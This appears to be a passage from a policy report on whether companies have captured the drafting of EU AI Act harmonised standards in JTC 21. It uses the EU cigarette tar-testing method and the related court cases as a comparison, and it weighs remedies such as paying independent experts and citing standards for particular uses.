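A provider can make the test easier to pass by choosing which melanomas are in it. If half of them are early ones, the product finds 83.5% overall and fails, but if only a quarter are early, it finds 90.25% and passes. A clause requiring "suitable" data lets the provider choose this mix. A clause could prevent that by requiring the same mix as in the clinics that will use the product.

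If software is judged on its average performance across all patients, it can miss every melanoma in a group that supplies 5% of them and still pass by finding 95% of the others. A phrase as short as "overall recall" may be enough to allow this.

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to define metrics in advance, but a standard might not make them report every test they run. Suppose software finds 88% of melanomas in the long run and must find 90% in a test on 100 cases. It has about a one-in-three chance of passing a single test, but about an 87% chance if the provider runs five and reports the best one. Calculating several metrics and declaring the one with the best result has a similar effect.

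A standard can regulate a provider's process instead of its results. For example, a clause could require the provider to "establish a procedure for assessing accuracy" without requiring any level of accuracy. Shrishak warns that a company can complete every required step against bias and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, told the campaigners that a focus on process makes an outcome harder to enforce.

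Each of these clauses may have an explanation other than capture. Data on early melanomas may be scarce, results for a small group may be meaningless, and a standard that covers every kind of AI can hardly avoid process duties. Showing capture would require knowing who asked for the clause, what reasons they gave, and whether the committee had a workable alternative.

### How cigarettes met the limit

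EU cigarette rules show how a test method can weaken a limit. A 2014 directive limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 milligrams (mg) of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO standards for measuring them. A machine smokes the cigarette while instruments collect and analyse the smoke. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The directive's method leaves these holes open, but smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips.

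The alternative, an "intense" method, blocks the holes and uses larger, more frequent puffs. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of cigarettes sold in Australia, gives the settings for both methods. The tar figures in the table come from *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), in which RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, compared its own intense measurements with the ISO values that manufacturers declared.

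| | ISO method in the directive | Intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each puff | 35 millilitres | 55 millilitres |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Blocked |
| Tar from Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg |
| Tar from Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg |

RIVM tested every brand of filter cigarette on the Dutch market. Under the intense method, tar was 1.7 to 17 times the declared value, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Every brand exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide, even though RIVM accepted readings of up to 12 mg for each to account for measurement uncertainty. Only three brands stayed within the nicotine limit.

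The machine smoked both Marlboros in the same way, so larger puffs cannot explain why the tar reading rises less than threefold for one and seventeenfold for the other. After an earlier test of 100 brands, RIVM attributed low ISO readings mainly to heavy filter ventilation. A manufacturer can therefore greatly lower its official tar figure by adding holes to the filter, while what the smoker inhales changes much less.

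The rule for uncertainty helped manufacturers too. According to DutchNews.nl's *Four in 10 cigarettes break rules on tar and nicotine* (2019), the Dutch product safety authority allowed a margin of 20% for tar and nicotine and 25% for carbon monoxide. It therefore enforced a tar limit of 12 mg, although the directive sets 10 mg.

Tobacco companies played a large part in developing the ISO method. Their research association, CORESTA, prepared methods that ISO's tobacco committee then turned into standards. In a 1993 letter that US litigation later made public, a Philip Morris employee estimated that industry made up about 80% of the ISO committee, and recommended doing the technical work in CORESTA and having ISO endorse it. When CORESTA discussed tests for hand-rolled cigarettes in 1996, it planned to invite government laboratories only after settling the method.

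In *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, a reply to critics submitted to a tobacco research journal in 2001, Baker (2014) disputes that the industry created the smoking-machine method on its own. Baker points out that a US government agency specified the first standard in 1966, three years before CORESTA published its own, and that laboratories compared their results extensively before ISO adopted a common method in 1991. Baker adds that the method was meant only to compare cigarettes under identical conditions, and that nobody expected it to predict what a person inhales.

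Baker's history is a good reason not to say that the companies invented a misleading test. But the laboratory comparisons show only that the method is reproducible, which its critics don't dispute. The method also compares brands poorly. Marlboro Prime has a tenth of Marlboro Red's tar when measured by the ISO method, but about 60% when measured by the intense method.

The cigarette case meets the presence test and largely meets the text test, since ISO adopted what CORESTA proposed. It also meets the outcome test, because the limits are supposed to protect health. The legislators share the blame, though, because they used a method for comparing brands to set a health limit. ISO has had an intense method with blocked ventilation holes since 2018, according to *Analysis of six aromatic amines in the mainstream smoke of tobacco products*, but the directive still refers to the old one.

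### What the courts decided about cigarettes

In 2018 a Dutch foundation against youth smoking, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, and 14 other organisations asked the product safety authority to take filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits in normal use off the market. The authority refused, and a Rotterdam court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice as case C-160/20.

According to its summary of the judgment, *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive makes the ISO method compulsory and that the legislators were entitled to refer to it. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests, but it does not forbid all industry participation. The companies' role at ISO was therefore not enough to invalidate the rule or, in this report's terms, to prove capture.

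The court did not decide whether the method reflects what smokers inhale. It refused to consider the studies the foundation relied on, because they appeared after the directive was adopted in April 2014. It also held that ISO standards bind companies that can obtain them, but not the general public unless the Official Journal publishes their text. If the standards did not bind the foundation, the Dutch court would have to judge the measurements by how people actually smoke and by a high level of health protection.

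The foundation then won in the Rotterdam court, which found that the ISO method conflicted with the directive because it took too little account of covered holes. The court left the Commission to find a method that complied, DutchNews.nl (2022) reported. The authority appealed, supported by Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other companies. In April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that the foundation could not rely on another method, because it had had access to the ISO standards. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) adds that access to such standards must be free and that the EU must bear the cost.

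After eight years, the foundation had won everyone the right to read the test but had not changed it. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Cigarette emissions* (2026), only the EU institutions can change it, and the Commission has the power to adapt the method to scientific progress. The campaign site TabakNee reports that the Dutch authorities agree in principle that the method is inadequate.

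Dyson won and the foundation lost largely because of where the tests appeared. The vacuum cleaner test was in a Commission regulation, so judges could compare it with the directive above it, whereas legislators had named the cigarette test in the directive itself. A test for AI in a harmonised standard is closer to Dyson's case, because the AI Act ranks above the standard and the Commission can withdraw the standard's citation. A patients' organisation that found a similar gap in the melanoma test would therefore have a better chance than the foundation had, though it would still need evidence as good as RIVM's.

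### The evidence on JTC 21

Researchers know about the tobacco companies' plans because courts forced the companies to open their archives. No similar archives are available for AI standards, so the evidence consists mainly of interviews, social media profiles and the draft standards.

Companies have unusually good access to the standards process, whether or not they supply most of its participants. In January 2025 the Commission accepted that they did, and called this a functional feature of technical standards. It later said the opposite, relying on a JTC 21 questionnaire that received 146 responses, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one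 in Turin that November. Heads of delegation must present the position their national body has agreed, so holding that role does not by itself show that they changed anything.

One participant, an anonymous expert, described people from seven countries supporting much the same view, who turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company defending each other's comments while representing different countries. Consensus depends on which interests support or oppose a proposal. Seven employees of one company represent one interest, but others in the meeting see only their names and countries. Both accounts describe a way a company could get its text into a draft, but neither identifies a clause that entered one this way.

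Two disputes concern specific text, and the companies seem to have lost both. In the first, US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard, according to an expert who sits on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management. The experts instead agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted the AI Act and replace what did not. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

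The other dispute was about the ISO definition of risk, which the same expert said would have let companies balance people's rights against profit and opportunity. No one had challenged the definition in the international committee until it came up in a regulatory context at JTC 21. In both disputes, the drafters and the Commission corrected the kind of text that would be expected to survive if companies had captured the process.

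Still, outsiders heard about these disputes because somebody resisted. A clause that a company proposed and nobody questioned would leave almost no public record. International standards are the most likely source of such clauses. More than a third of the standards on JTC 21's autumn 2024 list closely resembled ISO/IEC ones, and of the seven international standards with a named editor, six had editors who worked for companies. An expert without the time or money to attend the ISO meetings might first see a standard when most of its wording is already fixed.

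Some of the campaigners' sources suspected that large companies wanted the delays. Companies did benefit, since legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards were late. But *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024) reports broad agreement among the experts interviewed that the process is hard to understand and that too few experts are available. Those problems could explain the delays even if nobody planned them, and the delays also hurt small companies that need clear standards.

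Gornet also offers a convincing explanation for vague standards that does not depend on capture. Standards bodies write general requirements to avoid hard choices about values, and the trustworthiness framework may largely repeat what the law already requires. The result could be much the same as what companies would have asked for, so a vague accuracy standard would fail the public but would not prove that companies had captured the committee.

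The official replies do not settle whether companies have captured the process. Hallensleben acknowledged that large companies have more resources and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. In its letter to the Ombudsman, the European Commission relied on its own review of the standards as the safeguard. The attached reply from CEN and CENELEC covered only transparency and confidentiality, as the question had asked, and not the claims about coordinated experts.

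The evidence so far on JTC 21 clearly meets the presence test and is mixed on the text test. The outcome test cannot be applied yet because the public has not seen the accuracy clauses. Capture is a real risk, but this evidence does not prove it.

### Which remedies address which premise

No remedy deals with all four premises, and several would work only in combination.

| Remedy | Premise it weakens | Main difficulty |
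|---|---|---|
| Pay independent experts for drafting time | Only companies can afford to draft | Few people know both statistics and discrimination law |
| Count colleagues from one company as one interest | Drafters shape the text | Consultants would have to name their clients |
| Let the Commission lead on contested subjects | Drafters shape the text in companies' interests | Companies can lobby the Commission too |
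| Write standards for particular uses | Later checks miss vague clauses | JTC 21 would have more standards to write |
| Try to pass a bad product before citation | Later checks miss weak tests | It takes money and time |

Counting colleagues as one interest would take little effort and would fit the existing definition of consensus. Experts from the same company could still speak separately, but the chair would not treat agreement among seven of them as broad support. Experts would have to tell the chair who employs them or, if they are consultants, who is paying for their work, even if JTC 21 did not publish the answers.

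Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw propose a more ambitious change, which the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* calls a "twin track". CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside over common specifications where providers' interests conflict with those of the people affected or the subject is politically controversial. This would put choices about equality under public authority, but many subjects could fit either track. A test for melanoma software provides minimum health protection, yet it also determines how many errors patients with dark skin have to accept. Yeung and Shaw call for more work on the criteria.

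Moving the work to the Commission would not keep companies out of it either. Corporate Europe Observatory called the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission supported, at least as industry-friendly as standardisation. For cigarettes, elected legislators chose the unsuitable method themselves. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that heavy intervention by the Commission may damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Some intervention seems worth that risk where fundamental rights are at stake, but the Commission would have to explain its choices in public.

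Gornet recommends standards for particular uses, which could contain much more specific requirements than a single standard for all AI. An official can compare a test for melanoma software with what dermatologists achieve, but has no such comparison for a clause that also covers exam scoring and credit rating. Standards for particular uses would also make it easier to see whether a company had weakened the test.

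The most direct check on a method would be to try to cheat it. Before citing an accuracy standard, the Commission could ask an independent laboratory to get a melanoma product with a known weakness, such as poor results on early cancers, through the test without breaking any rule in the standard. If the laboratory succeeded by choosing easy photographs, JTC 21 would know which clause to tighten. Laboratories could have run a similarly simple experiment on cigarettes, by blocking the holes in the filter, before the EU wrote the limits into law.
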